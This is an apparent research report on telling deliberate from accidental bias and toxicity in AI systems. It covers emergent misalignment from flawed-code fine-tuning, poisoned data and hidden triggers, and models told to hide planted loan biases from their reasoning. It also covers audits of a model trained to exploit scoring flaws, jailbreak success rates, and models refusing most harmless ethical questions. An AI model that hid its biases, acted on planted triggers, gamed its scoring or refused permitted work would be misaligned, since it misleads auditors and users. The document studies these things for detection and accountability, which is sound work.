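Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, and strengthening a single one could make up to 62% of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This links the fine-tuning problem to pretraining text, but it does not show that deleting the stories would prevent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment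 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which models pretrained on four data mixtures all became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

The villain character may also be only part of the explanation. Costa and Vicente had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on flawed code. This suggests that fine-tuning on flawed code also damages a model's ability to portray characters with subtlety.

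### How completely retraining removes the problem

Wang and colleagues found the misalignment surprisingly easy to reverse. They trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps, using 120 examples by one of their counts and 200 by another, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%.

A model can pass the usual tests and still give bad answers when a prompt resembles the bad data it was trained on. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, which almost eliminated bad answers to ordinary questions. When they told the model to format its answers like computer code, the rate of bad answers was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

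The hidden problem was much larger when the training data mixed good and bad examples from the start. With 20% flawed code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answers like code. This is the more realistic danger, because a developer is more likely to have a few bad examples among many good ones than a dataset full of bad ones. Monitoring a model's internal features could help, since Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in their tests.

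Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, a technique meant to prevent this misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on flawed code under a system prompt that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant". The aim was to tie the bad behaviour to that prompt, so that the model would behave well without it. This worked on ordinary questions, but some innocent system prompts brought the misalignment back, especially one that told the model not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post.

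That prompt closely resembles the old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. It had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version fine-tuned on secure code. The result is not evidence of how xAI trained Grok, but it shows that the same instruction can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another. A deployer who writes such a prompt for someone else's model may have no way of knowing whether it is dangerous in that model.

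### When detoxification harms minorities

Attempts to reduce toxicity can introduce discrimination. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several methods for making language models less toxic and found that they made the models worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minorities. This happened because the methods relied on misleading patterns in collections of toxic text. If people or classifiers often label friendly messages in a dialect as toxic, a model trained on those labels will avoid the dialect as well as insults.

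Hartmann and colleagues argue that the problem now affects the whole process of building a model. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to filter pretraining text, which removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and writing by gay and transgender people. Many researchers then use Perspective to grade the finished models, so the classifier's mistake gives a good grade to a model that has learned to avoid these ways of writing.

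Switching to another classifier does not necessarily help. The documentation for Detoxify, a popular open alternative, warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. Some newer classifiers let developers write their own definition of harmful content, but the results then depend on how carefully they write it. Detoxification also works much better in some languages than in others, according to evidence cited in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), which replicated an earlier method in English.

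Keeping some toxic text and correcting the model later, as Li and colleagues did, might avoid part of the damage from filtering. But they measured the side effects on general web text, where a loss of ability in a less common dialect would hardly show.

Developers who filter text this way are usually trying to protect the groups they end up harming. In 2020, that was a good excuse for overlooking the side effects, but it is weaker now that researchers have documented them for years. A developer who knows about the problem and filters without checking what the filter removes is knowingly taking a risk, which could be recklessness.

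### Toxicity in newer models

Recent results depend heavily on whether the user was trying to get abusive replies. Dukić and colleagues got a low rate of high-risk replies from mainstream chatbots, but this is weak evidence about ordinary use because the analysts were deliberately looking for harmful replies.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, came closer to testing unrequested toxicity. They compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from. The models responded to 1,200 already toxic openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The table shows the average toxicity of their responses under neutral instructions and under instructions that forbade toxic text.

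| How the developer taught reasoning | Neutral instructions | Toxic text forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat models, no extra training | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Copying a stronger model | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| Rewards for good reasoning | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| Examples of written-out reasoning | 41.9% | 40.9% |

Developers had trained these models to solve problems, so the increase in toxicity looks like a side effect. The last group had the largest increase when the instructions encouraged toxicity, but its models may have been working poorly in general. They also refused to answer 83% of harmless ethical questions and got almost no factual questions right, so they may have been copying the tone of the prompt instead of responding to it.

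These open-weight models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones. Comparable figures for commercial models are scarce. Kini and colleagues found that the technical reports for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered safety and stereotyping but did not measure toxicity separately. A low rate of compliance with harmful requests is no substitute for that measurement, because a model could refuse every request for abuse and still occasionally insult someone who asked for something else.

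### Accident or design

These experiments show that web text, a badly chosen persona or flawed code examples can cause toxic output that nobody intended. Someone who wants toxic output can use the same methods. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could fine-tune a model on incorrect but innocent-looking data, which might get past safeguards that screen for openly malicious material. As with masking, the resulting toxicity could look accidental.

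Emergent misalignment therefore gives a company a plausible innocent explanation for a hateful chatbot, but investigators can check it. If they have the original model and the training data, they can repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the new model is also hateful. They can also test the chatbot on other subjects. Training on flawed code tends to produce deceptive, violent and power-seeking responses as well as bigoted ones, so it would be a poor explanation for a chatbot that behaved well except when it discussed one religion.

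Developers also have less of an excuse as time passes. Before 2025, hardly any developer could have foreseen that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazis, so the first such case was close to a pure accident. A company that fine-tunes a large model on unchecked data in late 2026 and tests only its programming before release has had almost two years of published warnings.

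## Experiments with bias planted on purpose

Researchers who find a gap between groups in a model's decisions usually have to guess at its cause. A few teams have avoided this by planting a bias themselves. Because they know what they planted, they can check whether an audit finds a deliberate bias and whether it looks different from an accidental one.

### Finding factors that a model doesn't mention

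The most relevant experiment is by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They built software that looks for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear among the reasons it gives. It uses paired tests, but it also chooses the cues:

- Propose: a language model reads 30 sample applications and lists factors that might sway a biased reader, such as religion or writing style. It does not see the tested model's decisions.
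- Alter: a second model writes two versions of each application that differ only in the chosen factor. A third model checks for other differences, and this check eliminated 42% of the candidate factors.
- Test: the tested model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether one version wins more often than chance would explain.
- Check the reasoning: where the two decisions differ, another model looks for the factor in the tested model's written reasoning. If the reasoning cites the factor in more than 30% of these cases, the software sets it aside as openly stated.

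The software has to adjust its significance threshold for the number of factors it tests. For one model's loan decisions, 84 factors reached the statistical test, so the software divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 84 to get about 0.0006.

Arcuschin and colleagues first ran the software on seven unaltered models from 2025, using applications for jobs, loans and university places. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for members of minority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In another test, an application listed a janitor's income as $156,564. The model described this as possible fraud when the application identified the janitor as Caucasian, but as "a strong income level" when the application identified the janitor as African American.

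All 22 gender biases that the software reported favoured women, and all 21 racial, ethnic or religious ones favoured minorities. These 43 results overlap, because the software often tested the same bias in several ways, such as by changing pronouns and then first names. It also reported that two models approved more loans when applicants wrote formally. Tone could act as a proxy for class or dialect.

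The list of findings omits biases that a model states, even when they are larger than the biases it includes. In one hiring test, better English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the software left this factor off the list because the model cited it in 79% of its responses. A factor also counts as cited if the model calls it irrelevant. A model could therefore write that race doesn't matter and favour one race anyway, and the list would still show no racial bias.

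Failure to find a bias is also weak evidence that none exists. In five runs on one model's loan decisions, the software found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice.

### The planted test

Arcuschin and colleagues then planted biases in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They chose 20 factors from the loan task and instructed the model to favour one side or the other of each. In half the cases they told the model to keep the preference secret, and in the other half to state it. This gave 80 cases (20 factors × 2 sides × secret or stated).

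The software found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly identified the direction of each one it found. It correctly set aside all 40 openly stated biases. The statistical test also detected the six secret biases that the software missed, but the check of the reasoning wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial arguments as an admission.

A real audit would be harder than this test. The software had already proposed all 20 factors, so the test did not show whether it would think of an unexpected one. The planted preferences were also absolute, whereas the natural biases shifted decisions by only a few points. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of several sizes in their own triage rankings to see which ones their statistics could detect. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. An audit of that size could miss a mild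 bias, planted or not.

The natural and planted results together show that the software's high score concerns whether an influence is stated in the model's output, not why the influence exists.

| | Reasoning rarely cites the factor | Reasoning often cites the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers planted the bias | Reported in 34 of 40 cases | Set aside in 40 of 40 cases |
| Researchers did not plant it | Reported, as with religion in loan decisions | Set aside, as with English in hiring |

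The software sorts cases by column and not by row, so it doesn't separate intended bias from accidental bias. It would report a bank's secret instruction to favour one religion in the same way as a preference that a model had picked up by accident. Anyone who could read the model's instructions would know which of the 80 biases came from secret instructions.

Models often don't mention factors that affected their decisions, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, so an omission does not prove that anyone is concealing a factor. A developer might also have trained a model not to remark on people's religion because it would be impolite, which would make an accidental bias look deliberately hidden.

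A model's openness about a bias does not prove that someone planted it on purpose either. Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes wrote that a university applicant's background "adds diversity value", even though the researchers had not told it to consider diversity. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they did not test this explanation.

### Poisoned training data

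Other researchers have planted bias in training data rather than in instructions. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) showed that an attacker could create gaps between groups by tampering with this data, even without full access to the model. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes an attack designed to make a classifier less fair while changing its overall accuracy as little as possible.

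Overall accuracy can hide such damage because it is an average. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants and the model's error rate for them doubles from 5% to 10%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points. A developer who checks accuracy for each group separately would easily see the problem, whether it came from an attack or poor data.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) found a similar weakness in toxicity tests. Poisoned models responded to African American English with racial stereotypes, often in polite language that a toxicity classifier scored as harmless. A separate check for stereotypes found associations such as "unintelligent or lazy". Hofmann and colleagues had found similar stereotypes without any planted data, so it is impossible to tell from the stereotypes alone whether someone tampered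 with a model.

Screening the data can fail as well. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on poisoned data that had little effect by itself. When they added clean, contrasting data, the same poisoned examples created a hidden trigger, a cue that brings out a behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show. One model that had never answered in German did so 72% of the time when the cue was present. None of the behaviours involved discrimination, but a developer who examined only the poisoned batch could wrongly conclude it was safe.

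A hidden trigger could arise by accident, so finding one does not prove sabotage. Clarke and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one of the specialised models had an unintended trait, the new model might show it only when handling that model's subject. The researchers have not tested this scenario.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

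In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The objective was to exploit flaws in how the model's work was scored, so the exercise did not test whether auditors can find prejudice.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, but none involved a protected characteristic. The closest was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, because it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. A tool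 that made the model write the user's messages as well as its own revealed the favoured group. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

Two other teams compared a suspect model with its base version from before fine-tuning. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (*Localize-and-Detect*, 2026) searched for the kind of task in which a poisoned model kept inserting the same name, place or phrase. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (*Distill to Detect*, 2026) trained a small add-on for the base version to imitate the suspect model. The add-on could reproduce only the strongest differences between the two models, which made a hidden preference easier for an AI auditor to notice.

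| Study | What the auditor could use | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Decisions and written reasoning | Secret preference between loan applicants | Found 34 of 40 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation | One of 14 hidden behaviours | Correct in 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and the best prompting tool | One of 14 hidden behaviours | Correct in 58.0% of attempts |
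| Sun and colleagues | Outputs and word probabilities from the model and its base version | Repeated names, places or phrases | Named the right task for 56 of 108 models, with a false alarm on 1 of 30 clean ones |
| Talaei and colleagues | The model and its base version | Preference for owls or for Fanta | Detection rose from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by these figures, but more access to a model did not always help. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse than the best tools for asking it varied questions.

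Comparing a model with its base version is especially useful for avoiding false alarms. When Sun and colleagues told their software which task to examine, it detected 64 of 108 poisoned models and raised no false alarms in 430 checks of clean ones. Without the comparison, it detected 107 of the poisoned models but raised 96 false alarms, affecting 28 of the 30 clean models.

Even with the base version, harmless training can look suspicious. The full method repeatedly flagged one clean model because fine-tuning had taught it to write "make sure" in its summaries. Talaei and colleagues also note that ordinary training can unintentionally create a hidden preference. These methods can show that fine-tuning changed a model, but not whether anyone intended the change.

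### Records that bear on intent

To separate deliberate bias from accidental bias, an investigator needs records of how people built and used the system.

| Record | What it can show | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt logs, including every edit to the system prompt | Whether someone told the model to favour a group, and who did so | Whether the writer of a vague instruction foresaw its effect |
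| Version history, with saved copies of the model | When the gap first appeared | Why it appeared |
| Data provenance: the source, date and supplier of each batch | Whether suspicious data came from the developer, a contractor or an outsider | Whether the supplier knew what the data would do |
| Training records: the target, the inputs and the reasons for choosing them | What the developer said it was trying to achieve | Whether the stated reason was a cover, as in masking |
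| Test results, with a list of who received them | Who knew of the gap, and from what date | Whether those people wanted it |

Suppose a bank's loan model approves Muslim applicants 6 percentage points less often than otherwise identical applicants. An investigator could run the same paired test on each saved version of the model. If the gap was zero in March and 6 points in April, the cause is probably something that changed between those two versions.

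The investigator could then test the April model with the March system prompt. If the gap disappears, the new prompt is responsible, and the investigator should be able to find out who wrote it from the log. If the gap remains, the investigator could retrain the March model several times, leaving out a different new batch of data each time. Testing each batch alone would be less reliable because a batch's effect can depend on the rest of the data, as Clarke and colleagues found.

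If the investigator traces the gap to old loan decisions that the bank bought from another lender, that would suggest an accident, unless messages show that someone chose those decisions because they disadvantaged Muslims. If a manager received a report of the gap in May and left the model running until September, the bank would be at fault for knowingly letting the gap continue from May, however the bias began.

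Das and Chantasantitam (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that the company building a model could plant the bias itself. It could also write innocent reasons into its training records. Records that predate any complaint are therefore more convincing, as are copies held by a data supplier or hosting company with no stake in the outcome.

A company can also keep records without disclosing them. xAI evidently had some record of the May 2025 edit to Grok's system prompt, but did not say who had made it.

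## Measurements of systems in use

Most people who study a commercial AI system never see its developer's records, so they buy ads, read conversations that users agreed to publish, or collect posts from social media. These methods can show who is harmed and sometimes how often, but they rarely show the instructions behind the harm.

### Ads that some groups never saw

Both deliberate and accidental discrimination could affect who saw housing and job ads on Facebook. An advertiser first chooses who may see an ad (targeting), and Facebook then decides which of those people actually see it (delivery).

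In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities" (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, *Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). A landlord who used that option to keep out Black tenants would have been discriminating on purpose. The reporters' test proved that Facebook allowed such ads, but it didn't measure how many landlords bought them. Facebook banned some of the options for housing ads, but advertisers could still get the same result with others. To settle a lawsuit, it later agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender and some kinds of location.

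Ali and colleagues then tested delivery, using ads with neutral targeting. They advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each, and ran all the ads at the same time with the same bidding strategy and target audience. Competition from other advertisers therefore could not explain differences in delivery between the ads. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's location indicated their race.

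In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% women, and ads for taxi driver jobs reached an audience that was 75% Black. The share of Black viewers ranged from 51% to 72% across the housing ads.

The cause is the auction that decides which ad a person sees. Facebook multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the viewer will respond, then adds a score for the ad's quality. If a forestry firm bids $2 per click, and the estimated click rate is 3% for men and 1% for women, its ad is worth 6 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman, leaving quality aside. A rival ad worth 4 cents for either viewer would win only the auctions for women, so the firm would reach only men even though it asked for both sexes.

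Ali and colleagues showed that the software made such predictions before users had reacted to an ad. They made pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank square but a computer could still read the image. When they targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% men for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests and about 45% men for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically female interests.

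An advertiser's budget also affected who saw its ads. The audience for identical ads was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one, because women cost more to reach. A small firm could therefore reach fewer women than men simply because it had little to spend.

Nothing in these results suggests that Facebook wanted women to miss forestry jobs. When the US housing department sued the company, Facebook said there was "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. It could not credibly say so after Ali and colleagues published their results in April 2019. They tested only their own ads, so the size of the skew in other companies' ads was uncertain. Even so, leaving the system unchanged after April 2019 was at least reckless unless Facebook had a good justification.

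### The settlement with Meta

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a US Justice Department case alleging that it discriminated in delivering housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Meta agreed to build. The system compares each group's share of an ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on someone's screen, with a balanced share calculated from all the ads that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days.

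Half the sum of the differences is what the settlement calls variance. If the balanced shares are 45% men and 55% women, and the ad's impressions go 30% to men and 70% to women, the variance is:

½ × (|45 − 30| + |55 − 70|) = 15 percentage points

For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the variance between the eligible audience and the people who see the ad to no more than 10 points by gender in 91.7% of ads, and by race in 81%. Meta detects racial discrimination through proxies, estimating race from surnames and postcodes.

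The system corrects an imbalance by changing bids. In the forestry example, multiplying the bid by 2.5 when the viewer is a woman would raise the ad's value from 2 cents to 5, enough to beat the rival. The software receives only a summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the imbalance, not any individual's race or gender. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the effect is the same as using those traits directly.

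Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads, with the correction switched on for one ad in each pair. In all 18 tests of race, variance was above 10 points without the correction and below 10 with it. In 15 of the 18 tests of gender, variance was already within 5 points without the correction. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for a balanced audience, so they used the average audience of the corrected ads. This may make the corrected ads look closer to the target than they were.

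Meta also voluntarily applies the system to job and credit ads, where it seemed to have much less effect. The researchers ran a hair product ad under each label.

| Label on the ad | Share of Black viewers |
|---|---|
| None, so no correction | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This evidence comes from only one ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta could correct delivery more strongly and did so only where the settlement required it.

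The settlement's terms also have gaps. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced, because the settlement measures impressions rather than people. Meta could also meet the racial target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads, which accounted for 79% of all impressions in a sample of American political ads. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta has exploited either gap. An outside reviewer checks compliance, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the data.

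The correction reduced the number of people an ad reached by 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups compared saw it less. The researchers' own method, which splits an ad's budget, reached more people in every group for less money, so fairness did not require reaching fewer people or spending more.

Meta planned to extend the system to insurance and other financial ads from January 2025. Nobody seems to have published a later independent audit, so it is unclear how well the system worked in 2026.

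### How much toxic text users request

Conversation logs include the user's instructions, which an outside observer of an ad or a post can't see. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million between April 2023 and May 2024. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's replies as toxic.

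OpenAI's classifier labelled 89% of the toxic user messages as sexual, a category that includes ordinary erotica as well as degrading material. It flagged only 0.14% of messages for hate and 0.70% for harassment.

The totals do not show how many toxic replies users had requested. If 1,000 exchanges include 100 toxic requests and 65 toxic replies, users could have requested all 65 replies, or only 40, with the other 25 unprompted.

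Better evidence comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations with 25 models on a free website between April and August 2023. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 223 of its user messages that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for harassment or hate but that contained none of the hostile phrases on the study's own list. Only 8% attacked the chatbot. Most of the rest asked it for toxic content, such as racist jokes or something offensive about a particular group. This shows that many users deliberately sought hateful text, but it does not show how often models produced such text for users who had not asked for it.

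Models differed greatly in how they responded to users' requests, so a user's request for toxic output does not settle whether the developer is responsible for it. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) counted the conversations in which the user or the model wrote something that OpenAI's classifier flagged.

| Model | Conversations with a flagged user message | Conversations with a flagged reply | Flagged replies per 100 flagged requests |
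|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 7,083 (23% of all) | 6,721 | 95 |
| Vicuna-13B | 15,925 (3%) | 13,463 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 368 (5%) | 109 | 30 |
| Claude 2 | 78 (3%) | 18 | 23 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 831 (3%) | 53 | 6 |

Users may have made worse requests of some models than of others, so Zheng and colleagues sent the same 50 jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) to several models. Llama-2-13B-chat gave a flagged reply to 16% of them, GPT-4 to 34% and a version of Vicuna-13B to 66%. The model's influence on toxicity also shows in WildChat, where the share of toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023.

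All of these models are old, and the people who used them were unusual. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted users who wanted to stay anonymous. Just 211 WildChat users sent one jailbreak for erotica 3,903 times, an average of about 18 times each. In the other log, Zeng and colleagues found that 37% of flagged messages exactly repeated an earlier one.

A newer collection, *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), has less toxicity from users. It contains 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links, gathered up to October 2025. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9% of user messages and 3.2% of replies. On all five chatbots, replies tended to be more toxic when the user's messages were more toxic. This could be because users elicit abuse, or because the classifier flags both sides of some conversations, such as those about racism.

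Grok stood out because the same classifier flagged 6.3% of its replies and only 4.0% of its users' messages. Users may not have asked for some of the flagged content. But Grok's replies were about six times as long as the messages, so they contained more text that could be flagged. People also choose which conversations to share, and may prefer funny or shocking ones.

AI companies could answer the question much better because they hold both the requests and the replies. However, their public reports mostly count enforcement actions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 but does not give the number banned for hateful content. Of 398,000 appeals, 42,000 succeeded. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that its figures can count several actions against a single piece of content.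 Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its chatbot.

Companies' other publications do not give a rate either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes cases of people misusing its models. In its safety tests, OpenAI uses examples based on real conversations, but it picks difficult ones and warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

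### AI-made hate on social media

Researchers who count hateful AI-generated images and videos can see what someone posted and how many people viewed it, but usually not the prompt.

*AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, covers 1,326 AI-made images and videos from 297 accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram, according to ThePrint. The posts dated from May 2023 to May 2025, and their themes included conspiracy theories and the sexualisation of Muslim women. The platforms removed none of the 187 posts that were reported to them.

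CyberWell's *AI Generated Antisemitism* (2026) covers 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026, which together had more than 30 million views. CyberWell, an Israeli non-profit that monitors antisemitism online, checked each post. It dates 98.4% of them to June 2025 or later and infers a sharp increase. An increase is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if CyberWell searched harder in later months or if platforms had already deleted older posts.

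TikTok acted on more than 88% of the posts in CyberWell's collection and Instagram removed 67%, according to The Algemeiner's *Antisemitic AI Videos Target Children With Disney-Pixar Style to Push Holocaust Denial*. Both rates are far higher than the zero CSOH found, but CyberWell and CSOH studied different countries, periods and kinds of hatred.

Neither collection can show what share of all posts is hateful, or what share of hateful posts is AI-made, because both groups searched for such material. By contrast, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) could estimate a total because it started from a random sample of Grok's images. CyberWell also reports that calls for violence against Jews, or justifications of it, were more than twice as common in AI-made antisemitic posts as in others. That comparison is useful only if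 CyberWell found both kinds of post in the same way.

Jewish Insider (2026) reported that the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, tested Instagram's recommendations by documenting 100 posts shown to accounts over 96 hours in March 2026. One AI-generated "rabbi" that spread conspiracy theories had more than 1.4 million followers.

*Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a test by the Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism. The project opened new Instagram accounts and searched for Jewish subjects. On one account, the first result for "synagogue" was an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist. After the researchers watched antisemitic videos for less than an hour, almost everything on the account's home page was antisemitic. The search result is more worrying than the home page because an ordinary user could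 see it without having shown any interest in such material.

The Nexus Project partly blames Meta's January 2025 decision to cut back moderation for spreading antisemitism. Meta said at the time that its moderation had gone "too far" and was censoring harmless posts. Both the decision and Meta's recommendation software could spread antisemitism without being meant to.

The people who make the images do not always want to spread hatred either. In the summer of 2025, fake pictures of Nazi concentration camps circulated widely. Makhortykh and Kuznetsova write in the journal Digital Hate Review that the people who made them apparently wanted payments from social media platforms. Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains that such pictures provoke strong emotions, and platforms pay for the resulting clicks. Someone who distorts the Holocaust for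 money may know that it will hurt people without aiming to hurt them.

The developer's role is even harder to judge from a post. CyberWell argues that AI companies' rules often describe harmful content too broadly and do not name the groups they protect, which makes coded hatred easier to generate. That may be right, but a finished video does not show whether the user got it with a plain request or after repeated attempts to get past the generator's safeguards. The company that runs the generator could check its logs for the prompt.

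## What courts and regulators require as proof

American law offers two ways to prove discrimination. In a disparate-treatment case, a worker must prove the employer's motive. In a disparate-impact case, the worker starts by showing a measured gap in outcomes between groups, and the employer's motive does not matter. For much of 2025 and 2026, the federal government tried to eliminate disparate-impact claims, while New Jersey and European countries still allow versions of them.

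### Proving intent

A worker who has no document or code that reveals the employer's motive usually has to prove intent indirectly. American courts handle this in three steps, which come from the Supreme Court's decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973):

- The worker shows that they were qualified and lost out in circumstances that suggest discrimination.
- The employer gives a lawful reason for the decision.
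- The worker shows that this reason is a pretext and that the real one was discrimination.

A learned model makes the last step difficult. The employer can say that the applicant's score was too low, and this may be true even if the model learned its scoring from prejudiced records.

The worker doesn't need these steps if the employer openly used the protected characteristic, as iTutorGroup allegedly did with age. A kind motive is not a defence. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, saying it wanted to protect unborn children. The Supreme Court treated the policy as intentional sex discrimination.

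Intentional discrimination is harder to prove when a practice looks neutral. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that gave military veterans preference over all other applicants for many government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators almost certainly foresaw that the law would mainly help men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, repeatedly lost jobs to men with lower exam scores. The Court still found no intentional discrimination against women, because a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

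*Feeney* concerned the Constitution, but courts draw a similar line under the employment statutes. Of the four levels of fault, disparate treatment through a neutral practice requires purpose, and knowledge is not enough. Suppose the employer finds that its postcode screener passes fewer Black applicants. If it regrets this but keeps using postcodes to reduce staff turnover, it is acting "in spite of" the effect, whereas a manager who keeps using them to exclude Black applicants is acting "because of" it. A court could treat the employer's decision to keep using postcodes as evidence of a hidden purpose, but would want other evidence too.

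### From a gap to an unjustified impact

Under Title VII, the employment statute, a disparate-impact case also has three steps:

- The worker identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups.
- The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

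Congress allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if a worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This could matter for opaque software, because a worker might be able to challenge a model's scores without identifying which of its thousands of inputs caused the gap.

Age claims fall under a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which is easier on employers. An employer can defend a practice by proving that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, and does not have to adopt a less harmful alternative.

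Federal agencies adopted a rough test for the first step in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The hypothetical warehouse screener passes 44% of white applicants and 29% of Black applicants:

Ratio: 29 ÷ 44 = 0.66

Lowest rate that would satisfy the rule: 0.8 × 44% = 35.2%

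With 1,000 Black applicants, the screener passes 290 and would have to pass 352 to satisfy the rule. But the ratio can mislead, as in these invented results.

| Applicants in each group | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio | Below four-fifths? | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | Yes | One more pass in group B would make the groups equal |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,200 | 0.84 | No | Chance could not plausibly explain a gap of 800 people |
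| 1,000 | 980 | 900 | 0.92 | No | The tool rejects group B five times as often |

The agencies' guidelines address the first two problems. They caution against relying on small samples, and they let officials act on a ratio above 0.8 if the gap is significant both statistically and in practice. Courts often ask whether a gap exceeds two or three standard deviations, meaning two or three times the typical size of a gap due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the warehouse screener's 15-point gap is about seven standard deviations.

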